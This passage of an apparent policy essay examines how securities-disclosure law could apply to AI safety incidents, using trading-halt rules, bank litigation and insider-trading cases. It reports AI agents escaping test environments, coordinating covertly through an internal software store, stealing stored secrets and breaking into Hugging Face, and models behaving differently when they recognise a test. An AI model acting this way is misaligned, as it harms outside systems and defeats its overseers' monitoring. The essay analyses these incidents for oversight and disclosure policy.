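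Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that public records will never show what happens inside a developer. Confidential reports may also be the best way to settle whether a share-price test catches serious failures. Once New York and Illinois begin collecting reports in 2027, officials there and in California could check how many of the incidents reported by listed developers also appeared in SEC filings. If companies told the states about ten grave failures and investors about only one, it would be hard to argue that the test catches what matters. The narrow legal definition of a critical safety incident would limit the sample, so the states would learn more if they also collected reports of near misses.

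Researchers could link known incidents to fines, lawsuits and lost customers, as Allmendinger and colleagues suggest, to find out whether the incidents missing from company filings really cost the companies nothing. They could also measure how Anthropic's shares move in the minutes after it announces an incident, when unrelated news has less effect on the price. Once large companies publish their European sustainability reports for 2028, researchers should be able to see whether a test based on harm to outsiders leads companies to disclose incidents that their American filings omit.

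The values of p and H will remain uncertain whatever the filings contain. An investor who reads that a model has escaped from a test cannot easily tell whether the chance of a disaster has risen by two percentage points or hardly at all.

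## When a model failure becomes a reportable fact

Even the developer's own staff often cannot tell, at least in the first days, whether a model failure is reportable. This is a problem for any duty of prompt disclosure, because the time allowed runs from when the company becomes aware of the news. The rules assume that a company can recognise bad news about itself. It usually can when it loses a contract or its sales drop, but much less often when a model misbehaves in a test.

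### How a model failure differs from a drop in sales

Unlike financial news, which is measured in money, model failures have no common unit. When McPherson's distributor nearly halved its sales forecast, anyone could compare the new figure with the company's profit guidance. OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face server processes on which its agents had run code. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Neither figure converts into dollars or lives. This makes it harder for an officer to see that a failure is material, and for a court to say that the officer should have seen it. The difficulty does not excuse silence, since ASX expects a company to announce a known event before it has worked out the cost.

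Accounting standards also specify when a company must report a loss. Under IAS 37, the international standard on provisions, a company records a probable loss from a past event once it can estimate the amount reliably. It must describe a less likely loss in its notes unless the chance is remote, and auditors check both judgements. No comparable standard for AI developers defines when a bad test result becomes a failure. In August 2026 OpenAI was still developing a framework to define which kinds of model behaviour its staff must escalate. A judge deciding what a reasonable developer would have noticed would have little basis for comparison.

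Poor sales reach the finance director quickly through the management accounts, but the first person to see a model failure may be a researcher or an on-call engineer. On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity brought the store down. Other failures go unnoticed in logs, as Anthropic's January break-in did until August. Under the Australian rule, a company is aware of information only if an officer has it or ought to have it, so an on-call engineer, who is not an officer, can know about a failure without the company being aware of it.

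A model may behave differently each time it runs, so repeating a test may not confirm a failure in the way that re-adding the figures confirms a sales total. The Claude research model that broke off its attack in the original incident kept going in most of the re-runs. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, a team that repeats the test 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing, and it would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour again. Failing to reproduce a problem is therefore a poor reason to call it too indefinite to report. If the model has already entered another company's systems, the break-in is a fact whatever the re-runs show, though they may help explain why it happened.

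Financial accounts have no equivalent of a simulation. A model that attacks a fictional company in a test may have mistaken the test for reality, or it may have attacked only because it recognised the test. Two newer Claude models took harmful actions in a simulation only after correctly stating that it was a simulation. A developer could honestly call any prediction of real-world behaviour from that result a matter of supposition. But the earlier Claude models attacked real companies after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, so a developer cannot dismiss such results.

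The meaning of a model failure can also change long after the event. On 8 May an OpenAI agent that could not reach the internet tried to get round the block, failed, and left a stray file in the software store, an event nobody would have reported. Within a week other agents were leaving one another requests in the same place, and by 26 May some had reached the internet with the help of what they had shared. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

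Later models can also change how significant an earlier failure is. One of the research models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned model. A failure in an experiment matters more if a model from the same family is about to go on sale. Officers can't disclose in May what becomes clear only in August, so an adapted rule would need to set a new reporting deadline when a company learns that an old event was worse than it thought.

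### What the exceptions would cover

Two of ASX's exceptions, for matters too indefinite to disclose and for information generated for internal management, could together cover most evaluation results. Developers run evaluations largely to decide whether to release a model, change it or keep testing, which is internal management in the ordinary sense. A company could also easily call a single strange run indefinite. It can keep such results private, even if they would move its share price, as long as they stay confidential and a reasonable person would not expect it to publish them. Anthropic's 80 per cent figure would probably have qualified for an exception.

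The exceptions would let a company keep an evaluation report private, like a board paper, but not a price-sensitive break-in during the evaluation. The company also could not keep a result private for long by calling it a draft, as Australasian Lawyer's account of the McPherson's ruling shows.

A developer's public claims about safety would narrow the exceptions further. Telling investors that it tests dangerous models in sealed environments is similar to giving profit guidance. If its staff then learn that agents keep getting out of those environments, a reasonable person would expect a correction, as they would from a company whose profit forecast no longer held.

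Legislators adapting the rule could keep ordinary test scores within the exceptions but exclude from them any failure in which a model acted on a real outside system without permission. Staff could apply this distinction without estimating a share price or the probability of disaster, and it would have covered the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic. It would not cover dangerous abilities that a model has shown only inside a sealed test, and the developer would still have to judge what those results meant.

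### The Commonwealth Bank litigation

No court has decided when a developer becomes aware of a model failure. The closest decided case is the shareholder litigation against Commonwealth Bank, in which software failed and the evidence was in the bank's own data. Australian banks must report cash transactions of $10,000 or more to AUSTRAC. For about three years from November 2012, the bank failed to file about 53,000 of these reports, according to the Full Federal Court's judgment in *Zonia Holdings Pty Ltd v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (Murphy, Moshinsky and Button, 2025). The missing reports covered about $624.7 million that customers had paid into the bank's deposit machines. The deposits went through, so customers had no reason to complain.

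The shareholders argued that the bank should have told the market long before AUSTRAC sued it in August 2017. The trial judge, David Yates, dismissed both class actions in May 2024. He held that the information the shareholders wanted published was incomplete, and that a reasonable person would not have expected it to have a material effect on the share price.

A year later the Full Court partly disagreed. It found that the information was material and that the bank had broken the disclosure rule, but only from on or about 24 April 2017, more than 18 months after the period of missing reports ended (Commonwealth Bank, *Final Appeal Orders in Shareholder Class Actions*, 2025). Boardman and Rose (2025) explain in *Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) appeal* that the breach concerned parts of the bank's "deemed knowledge", meaning what the law treats a company as knowing. The judgment also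 set the limit for facts buried in a database.

The High Court overturned the finding of breach on 2 December 2026 because the Full Court had treated completeness as part of materiality instead of considering it first, as Justice Yates had done. Besides the mitigating facts about the late reports, Australasian Lawyer lists several about the bank's separate failure to monitor 778,370 accounts. That failure was intermittent and affected only some employee-related accounts, and about a quarter of the affected accounts were inactive.

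Someone suing a listed developer would face the same test. A claim that OpenAI should have announced in late May that its agents had reached the internet would also have to include any favourable facts the company knew at the time, such as that the agents were in a research environment and had harmed nobody.

Proving loss was a separate obstacle for the shareholders, who measured it by the fall in the share price after AUSTRAC announced its proceedings. Maurice Blackburn, a law firm that acted for shareholders, explains that both lower courts found no "economic equivalence" between that announcement and what the bank should have disclosed. Investors learned in August that a regulator was suing the bank. The bank could not have disclosed this in April because AUSTRAC had not yet decided what to do. According to the High Court of Australia's *Zonia Holdings Pty Ltd v. Commonwealth Bank of Australia*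 case page, the shareholders wanted to recover for a proportion of the fall. The court did not need to decide whether they could.

Shareholders would find it hard to sue over undisclosed early warnings of a model failure for the same reason. News in May that agents had reached the internet would have moved a share price far less than news in July that they had broken into another company, and shareholders would struggle to show how much of the July fall was caused by the company's silence in May. Claims about earnings are easier to prove. McCullough Robertson's *Shareholder class actions in Australia* (2026) reports that shareholders proved breach, causation and loss against both Brambles, a logistics company, and Worley. Both companies had given the market earnings guidance, so the undisclosed fact and the eventual announcement both concerned earnings.

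The High Court decided the bank's case on completeness, so it did not change the Full Court's limit on deemed knowledge. Together with the Worley ruling, which Neilson describes, that limit suggests how an Australian court might treat a developer's logs. An alert from a monitoring tool is information the company has, and reasonable systems should bring serious alerts to an officer. But the company may not have information about a pattern in millions of log entries if nobody has searched them.

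### The Hugging Face dates under four clocks

The table uses OpenAI's August report to show how the deadline for disclosing the Hugging Face breach would have depended on when the clock started. It assumes that OpenAI was listed, that each event met the definition in the rule concerned, and that whatever its staff knew counted as the company's knowledge. It also assumes that OpenAI decided an event was material on the day it learned of it, because the clock for the American cyber item starts with that decision. News that arrived at a weekend is counted from Monday. These assumptions produce the earliest plausible deadlines.

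| What OpenAI's staff knew | ASX rule: immediately | US cyber item: 4 business days | California's SB 53: 15 days | EU Code: 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | 26–27 May | 1 June | 10 June | 31 May |
| 27 June: on-call staff traced network probing to an evaluation | 29 June | 2 July | 12 July | 2 July |
| 5 July: responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the software store | 6 July | 9 July | 20 July | 10 July |
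| 19 July: an alert led staff to stop the evaluation | 20 July | 23 July | 3 August | 24 July |
| 20 July: evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | 20–21 July | 24 July | 4 August | 25 July |

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, in time for every deadline in the last row. If the deadlines had run from 5 July, OpenAI would have missed them all, California's by one day. The starting date therefore matters more than the length of the deadline.

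A report based on the 5 July discovery would have described agents taking control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. It could not have mentioned Hugging Face, because the agents did not run commands on its servers until 11 July. The ASX, American and European deadlines would all have fallen before that break-in. Such a report might not have put Hugging Face on guard, since OpenAI thought it had closed the gaps. But writing it would have required somebody senior to ask what the agents had been doing. At the time, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' messages mattered.

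Under the Australian rule, 5 July is the earliest date on which there is a strong case that the incident was reportable. By then there had been an outage and responders had found an administrator-level compromise, which a reasonable reporting system would have brought to an officer's attention. The case for late May is much weaker because, although OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered a faster response, a court should not judge an officer by hindsight.

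The American cyber item covers threats to the reporting company's own systems and information, so it fits the attacks on OpenAI's systems better than the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's cloud. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have struggled to deny that this was a cyber incident, but it could still have argued that the incident was immaterial or taken a reasonable time to decide whether it was material.

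The other two columns are more hypothetical. California has said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, so the law's reporting deadline would never have applied. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blames for it.

The public record also omits the facts a court would focus on. OpenAI refers to "an internal team" that saw the signs in May, but does not name the team, say whom it told, or say when any director or senior executive first heard. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Under a disclosure rule, missing a sign is very different from failing to act on it, because a company that failed to act on a sign had seen it. The outside investigation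 cannot settle the matter because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes everything in the first three rows of the table.

### The incentive not to look

If a duty to publish depends on what a company knows, the company can avoid the duty by knowing less. Monitoring tools turn raw logs into alerts that lawyers can later find. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one leading developer's monitoring of its own AI agents.

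These invented figures illustrate the incentive. Suppose a monitoring system costs $5 million a year, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a failure that it would catch. Catching the failure early saves the developer $80 million in damage, or an average of $8 million a year. The system is therefore worth $3 million a year more than it costs, so the developer buys it.

Now suppose the law makes the developer publish any failure it discovers, and publication costs it $60 million in lost business. Without monitoring, a failure becomes public only one time in five. The developer expects to lose $6 million a year from publicity if it monitors and $1.2 million if it does not. The difference of $4.8 million is more than the $3 million monitoring was worth, so the developer does better by switching monitoring off.

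Developers have other reasons to monitor their models. OpenAI's agents attacked its own infrastructure, and no company wants to learn of such an attack from its customers. Safety staff would object to switching monitors off, and some would resign or talk to reporters. There is no evidence that a developer has weakened its monitoring to avoid a reporting duty, although such a decision would leave few traces. The more likely danger is a series of small choices, such as leaving one kind of test unmonitored, keeping logs for a month instead of a year, or not asking an engineer to write up an odd result. Arnold and Llerena's warning about skipped risk assessments applies to these choices too.

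### Constructive knowledge and minimum monitoring

The oldest answer to this problem is constructive knowledge, which means treating a company as knowing what it ought to have known. Australia's listing rule already does this with the words "ought reasonably". In the example above, a fine for failing to know would apply only when an undiscovered failure came to light, which happens in one year out of 50, so the fine would have to exceed $90 million to make monitoring worthwhile again. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be enough for any developer with turnover above about $3 billion.

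Large fines help only if a court can tell what the company ought to have known. The Commonwealth Bank ruling protects a company from having to know everything that could be found in its databases, which is fair to a bank with millions of customers. But the same rule could excuse an AI developer for not reporting the failure that the public most needs to hear about. Few companies train frontier models, and their monitoring changes from month to month, so judges have no settled industry practice to look to.

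Minimum monitoring duties would provide a standard for judging whether a developer had monitored its models adequately. A law could require a developer to monitor every test of a model's dangerous abilities, keep the logs for a fixed time, search them at set intervals, and send serious alerts to a named officer. A developer that failed to do so would break the law even if it had not missed anything.

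Banking law already required Commonwealth Bank to file the reports and monitor the accounts, so AUSTRAC did not have to prove what any officer knew about them. In 2018 the bank paid a A$700 million penalty for breaching money-laundering law. Its shareholders, who had to prove awareness, materiality and loss, recovered nothing. The comparison is imperfect because AUSTRAC's case included other failures and the bank had admitted its breaches. Still, it suggests that a regulator enforcing a plain duty to monitor will often do better than investors trying to prove who knew what.

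Monitoring duties would not ensure that staff recognise a serious incident. On 27 June OpenAI's tool worked and its staff investigated promptly, but the people on call did not think the result serious enough to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has since concluded that recognising such behaviour can take expertise from several teams, including alignment, safety and security. It plans to set severity levels that trigger escalation, for example when agents try to get round a boundary or coordinate across separate runs without permission. A regulator could adopt those triggers, but it would need to revise them often, because the agents' methods changed between May and July.

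### A short notice first, then fuller reports

Staged reporting addresses a different cause of delay, when a company does not yet understand what happened. The company would publish a short notice within days and add details as it established them. Arnold and Llerena, who would allow a simple notice first, think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have fairly relaxed deadlines. That may be right for the full report, but it is less convincing for the notice, because Hugging Face spent several days replacing credentials without knowing whose agents had taken them.

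Hugging Face's disclosures show how staged reporting works in practice. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a first notice in which the company said it was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. The company's technical reconstruction on 27 July added a detailed timeline. Later edits corrected the length of the attack and the description of the datasets, and on 30 July the company clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it. A rule that required a complete account at the outset would have delayed the warning or exposed the company to a possible lawsuit over each correction.

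A first notice should therefore contain only what staff can establish quickly: what the model did, which outside systems it reached, when anyone at the company first saw signs of trouble, whether the danger continues, and what the company does not yet know. It should not have to explain the cause or classify the event. OpenAI took weeks to see the breach as misalignment, and Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of why Claude attacked real companies. SB 53, by contrast, requires a judgement about deception at the start.

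The High Court's insistence on complete information could discourage early notices, because a company's lawyers may advise it to wait until it knows every mitigating fact. Legislators could prevent this by protecting a company from liability for honest gaps and errors in a first notice if it labels the notice as provisional and corrects it promptly. The protection should not cover facts the company knew but left out. If the people who wrote OpenAI's July announcement already knew about the May signs, OpenAI could not have used the protection to excuse omitting them.

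The later reports also need deadlines. On 21 July OpenAI promised a technical report "in the coming weeks" and published it on 26 August. A company with more to hide could delay its report for longer, and the public might remember only the first and least informative account. The EU Code's fixed schedule for updates and a final report would prevent that delay.

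## How much can be published safely, and who may trade meanwhile

If a developer publishes a short notice first and a full report weeks later, some people will know much more than the public in the meantime. They may include the developer's staff, a government agency, an outside tester and the company that the model attacked. Some of what they know is too dangerous to publish yet, and they may be able to use some of it to profit from trading shares.

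### What could help an attacker or a rival

The most obvious hazard is publishing a flaw that nobody has repaired. If a model enters a company's servers through a software error, anyone who reads a description of the error can try to exploit it the same day at every other company that runs the software. Once those companies have installed a fix, the description is mainly useful to defenders. The instructions and tools that led one model to break out of a test stay dangerous for longer, because they might work on another developer's model and no single fix would cover every model.

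| Detail | Who could misuse it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Date, type of event, harm, whether the danger continues, open questions | Hardly anyone | Within days |
| Name of the organisation attacked | Attackers looking for a weak target | When it agrees or has repaired its systems |
| Unrepaired software flaw | Attackers | After a fix, or at a fixed deadline |
| Instructions and tools that produced the behaviour | People who want another model to do the same | In summary, after review |
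| Model design and training methods | Rivals | Only what explains the failure |

The details in the first row are also the ones the public needs most. Hugging Face's first notice helped its users protect themselves and gave other attackers very little useful information.

### Evidence from software flaws

Security researchers have long argued about how soon to publish a software flaw. Most have settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately, gives it a set time, often 90 days, to fix the flaw, and then publishes.

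Publishing a software flaw attracts attackers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had found before the public did. Attacks increased up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. But attackers had already been using the flaws for an average of 312 days, so secrecy had mostly kept the victims from knowing about them.

Publication also puts pressure on the maker to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Project Zero, a Google team that finds flaws in other companies' software and enforces a 90-day deadline, reported that the average repair time fell from about 80 days to 52 in three years. The report had no comparison group, so other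 improvements may explain part of the fall. These findings favour a short period of secrecy with a fixed end.

Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced each flaw within a week of reporting it to the maker. It publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. A first notice of an AI incident could follow the same pattern.

But even a brief notice can reveal too much. In October 2017 researchers announced that chips made by the German company Infineon had been producing weak keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. They released a tool for finding affected keys and held back the full attack for about two weeks. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) showed how quickly an expert could work out an attack from that limited announcement. If the danger lies in an idea, experts may be able to work it out once they know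 where to look.

### Who can trade before the notice

In July 2017 the credit bureau Equifax discovered that hackers had stolen data on more than 140 million people, and it told the public on 7 September. Equifax had not briefed Jun Ying, a technology executive at one of its units, but he guessed the truth when colleagues asked for his help with what they described as another company's breach. Before the announcement he sold shares for more than $950,000, avoiding a loss of about $117,000, and he later went to prison for four months. A trading ban that covered only the people Equifax had briefed would not have covered him. An AI developer should therefore ban trading by everyone whose work relates to an incident, including the engineers who handle the logs.

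The outsiders are harder to control. Regulation FD covers what a company tells brokers and investors, so it would not normally apply when a developer briefs an intelligence agency, an evaluator such as METR or a company its model has hacked. American insider-trading law covers these people only if they breach a duty by trading. Federal officials have such a duty, as Congress confirmed in 2012, and so does an evaluator that has agreed to keep the findings secret and not to trade. A hacked company that traced the attack to a listed developer without being told probably has no such duty, so it could sell the developer's shares before anyone announced the incident. Australian and EU law is stricter and bans trading by anyone who knows they hold inside information, however they got it.

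In the United States, someone who promises to keep information confidential may still be free to trade on it. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed an insider-trading case against the investor Mark Cuban, reasoning that an agreement to keep news confidential does not by itself include an agreement not to trade. An appeal court revived the case without settling that point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A developer should therefore put an explicit trading ban in its agreements with evaluators.

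Rival developers may have such news too, through the sharing agreement of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The forum's description of the agreement covers intellectual property and competition law but does not mention insider trading. The agreement limits members to nine uses of the information, all related to safety, which should rule out trading on it.

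The ban also needs to cover other companies' shares. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. He bought options on the shares of Incyte, a similar company, and in 2024 a jury found him liable for insider trading. Medivation's policy had barred staff from using its secrets to trade in other listed companies, which helped the SEC's case. Someone who knows that an AI model has broken into a listed cloud provider could make more by betting against the provider's shares than against the developer's.

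Agreements of this kind suit an evaluator but not a victim, which may need to warn its own customers at once. Early publication is better for the victim. Anthropic told the public about its models' break-ins three days after it told the first victims. A listed developer could shorten that gap to a day by publishing a notice that does not name the victim.

The longer a company stays silent, the more likely a leak becomes. In Australia, a leak ends the confidentiality exception. In the EU, a company that gives inside information to someone with no duty of confidentiality must publish it at the same time. The company must also keep a list of everyone with access to the information. An AI developer that briefs outsiders about an incident would be wise to have an announcement ready.

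### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A secret kept for much longer came out in December 2026, 13 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It went back to private talks that began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

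The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the request came before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. VandeHei adds that officials feared China might steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company paused. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has since pushed back on the reports.

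On 2 December the government issued two public warnings. In one, the NSA and two other agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In the other, the NSA alone wrote of "a significant threat". *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes wording that shows the NSA was describing the discoveries together with the older danger from quantum computers. This removes some of the conflict, but few traders would have read the warning that closely.

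That evening Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote on X: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He told one user to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key encryption. When another asked whether someone had cracked the common 2,048-bit RSA, he replied, "There are things worse than that," but later deleted the reply. *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026) also reports that an outside cryptographer guessed the problem was with 256-bit elliptic curves. A second cryptographer objected that the NSA had dropped one such curve from its approved list years ago, so the agency's warning was not evidence of a breakthrough.

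Markets moved before anyone had confirmed what the weaknesses were:

| Asset | Movement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Down 14%, from about $59,300 to $50,900 | Night of 2 December to the next morning |
| Anthropic | Up 7.1%, to $119.68 | 3 December |
| Cloudflare | Up 17.1% | By midday on 3 December |
| Palo Alto Networks, a security company | Up 16.9% | By midday on 3 December |
| Strategy, which holds bitcoin | Down 13.9% | By midday on 3 December |

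The share prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to authorise payments. *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call* (Grigera Naón, 2026) described Thursday's fall as bitcoin's biggest one-day fall in two years. Prince's posts were only one possible cause, since traders were also reacting to the official warnings and to movements of long-untouched bitcoin. By 5 December the price was about $43,300.

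Anyone who knew on 1 December what the government would announce could have made a lot of money, and some of the best trades would have been in assets other than the developers' shares. Landymore's *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet* (2026) reports that critics accused Prince, the CEO, of fearmongering while his company's shares soared. Prince said that he held no cryptocurrency. EconoTimes' *Deaton Says Bitcoin, Futures and ETF Traders May Have Claims* (2026) reports that the lawyer John Deaton suggested people who lost money might have legal claims, but only if the warnings were knowingly or recklessly false.

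On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum encryption, and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026), Reviery separated the claims readers could check from those they had to trust, and complained that the companies had said who made the discoveries but almost nothing about the discoveries themselves.

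### What Anthropic owed its investors

Neither the joint statement nor VandeHei's account mentions a securities filing by Anthropic about the findings. American law probably did not require one, because no item on Form 8-K covers the discovery of a new capability.

The shares that Anthropic sold in November raise a harder legal question. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 2 November, when the talks that VandeHei describes had been going on for months. Investors would need to know whether Anthropic had made its discoveries by then to judge whether they had a claim under the stricter liability that applies to a prospectus. The companies say only that they made them "in recent months".

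It is also unclear whether the findings were material. The 7.1 per cent rise falls between the two levels in ASX's rule of thumb, and it came two days before Anthropic publicly confirmed its role. Investors may have been reacting to general demand for better security. Still, an alarming discovery does not seem to have hurt the company's shares, so a trading ban should cover buying as well as selling.

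Anthropic would have had less freedom under Australian rules. It could have relied on the exception for trade secrets while the findings stayed confidential, but the rumours about a broken cipher might have made the exception unavailable. Even if the rumours were wrong, ASX could have demanded a statement to correct a false market, and Anthropic would have had to answer without revealing where the real weakness was.

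To protect national security, one SEC rule forbids companies to include classified information in any filing, and the Attorney General can delay a cyber filing for a few months at most. That delay would suit a hacked server better than a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, because a company can repair a server in days, while organisations worldwide may need years to replace their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic do not expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027.

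### What carries over to a model failure

The models in the cryptography case did what the researchers wanted. Nobody lost control of them and they attacked no one, so the case is poor evidence of how a developer would report a failure. A discovery of this kind also makes the developer look capable, whereas a failure embarrasses it, so the same request for secrecy deserves more suspicion after a failure.

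The reasons for secrecy are usually weaker too. In the cryptography case, the danger was in revealing the method, but after a break-in the developer can report that its model entered another company's systems and leave out how it did so. The date of the cryptographic discovery might help a foreign code-breaker estimate how hard the mathematics was, but knowing when staff first noticed a model misbehaving would help an attacker very little.

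The leaks would probably be similar. Governments, rivals and security companies would all receive briefings, and hints from any of them could move prices. The two official warnings and Prince's posts left traders to guess which systems were in danger. A single agreed notice might have calmed them, but bitcoin might have fallen further if the notice had named elliptic curves.

### Who should decide what to withhold

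Layered disclosure would give different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get the short notice within days. A safety authority would get a confidential technical report, and victims would get whatever they needed to repair their systems. The developer would publish the rest once the danger had passed or a deadline had expired.

The developer should not have the final say on what to withhold, because it cannot easily separate dangerous facts from embarrassing ones. An attacker would have learned almost nothing from the May warning signs that OpenAI left out of its July announcement. The law should therefore specify what the first notice must contain, so that a developer needs permission to leave anything out.

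An intelligence agency has the expertise to say which details are dangerous, but it is not a neutral judge either, because it may want to keep a useful weakness secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. In May 2017 criminals used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. VandeHei reports that the NSA already scrutinises unreleased AI models, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime".

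A civilian safety authority would be better, with the NSA as an adviser. The authority should approve each omission in writing and set a date to reconsider it. The developer should tell the public that it has withheld something, what kind of detail it is, and who agreed. A second agency can then check the withheld part. Britain's cybersecurity officials did something similar in December, when they confirmed that the undisclosed discovery was real and posed no immediate threat. Readers still had to take this on trust, but they no longer had to rely only on the companies and the government they had consulted.

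## What a trading halt would protect, and what stopping a model would

If news of a safety incident starts to leak before the developer can publish it, a stock exchange can halt trading in the developer's shares until everyone has the same information. This protects investors, but to protect everyone else, somebody has to stop the model, which may still be running.

### Who can halt trading, and for how long

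An Australian company can ask for a trading halt when it has price-sensitive news that it cannot yet announce. Under rule 17.1 in ASX's *Trading halts, suspension, removal* (2019), the company must give its reasons, say how long the halt should last and what event will end it, and confirm that it knows of no reason for ASX to refuse the request. ASX does not have to agree. A halt that starts on a Monday afternoon can last until trading opens on Wednesday. A company that needs longer can request a suspension under rule 17.2. Under rule 17.3, ASX can also suspend the shares without a request, for instance if the company breaks a listing rule or the market would otherwise be disorderly or uninformed.

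ASX's *Trading Halts and Voluntary Suspensions* (2018) explains that the exchange keeps interruptions to trading to a minimum and publishes each written request for a halt, in which the company must describe the general nature of the coming announcement. In one of ASX's examples, an earthquake has badly damaged a remote mine, and the owner needs 48 hours to fly in experts and report. ASX would probably grant a halt for that time, and the market would learn of the earthquake from the published request. A developer that knows its model has escaped from a test, but not how far it got, is in a similar position.

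Under HKEX's *Guidance on trading halts* (2015), a company listed in Hong Kong must apply for a halt as soon as reasonably practicable if it cannot promptly announce inside information or if such information may have leaked. HKEX's *Main Board Listing Rule Amendments* limit a halt to two trading days, after which it automatically becomes a suspension. The exchange can also impose a halt or order trading to resume. The legal duty to disclose continues during a halt, so a company cannot use one to postpone publication.

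On Nasdaq, a halt mainly gives investors time to absorb news that the company is ready to publish. Companies must give Nasdaq at least ten minutes' notice of certain announcements during the day, and the exchange then decides whether to halt trading, normally for half an hour. Its list of events covers earnings, mergers, new products, legal or regulatory developments, and anything that requires a Form 8-K, but has no entry for safety failures. All other American markets must observe the halt, according to *Trading Halts, Delays and Suspensions*, a guide from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

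The SEC can suspend trading in any share for up to ten business days to protect investors and the public interest. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* lists doubts about the accuracy of a company's public information as one reason for doing so. Most suspensions have involved companies whose shares trade outside the exchanges and that publish too little current information, so suspending trading in a large AI developer's shares would be very unusual. A suspension can also lead to a longer halt. In November 2025 the SEC suspended trading in Charming Medical, a small Nasdaq company, for two weeks. Nasdaq then halted the shares until the company had fully answered its questions (Nasdaq 2025).

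### Whether halts help prices adjust

Supporters of halts argue that investors need time to read the news and work out a new price. Opponents reply that prices adjust through trading, so a halt only delays the adjustment and concentrates orders at the reopening.

The best-known test supports opponents of trading halts. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared halts with "pseudohalts", periods of continuous trading matched to the halts by time of day, length and the size of the price movement relative to the market. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230 per cent higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50 to 115 per cent higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, but the extra volume lasted into the third day.

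Frino, Lecce and Segara (2011), in *The impact of trading halts on liquidity and price volatility*, applied the same method to the ASX and also found more volume and volatility after halts. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, and investors could trade fewer shares at the best prices. They concluded that halts make the market work worse.

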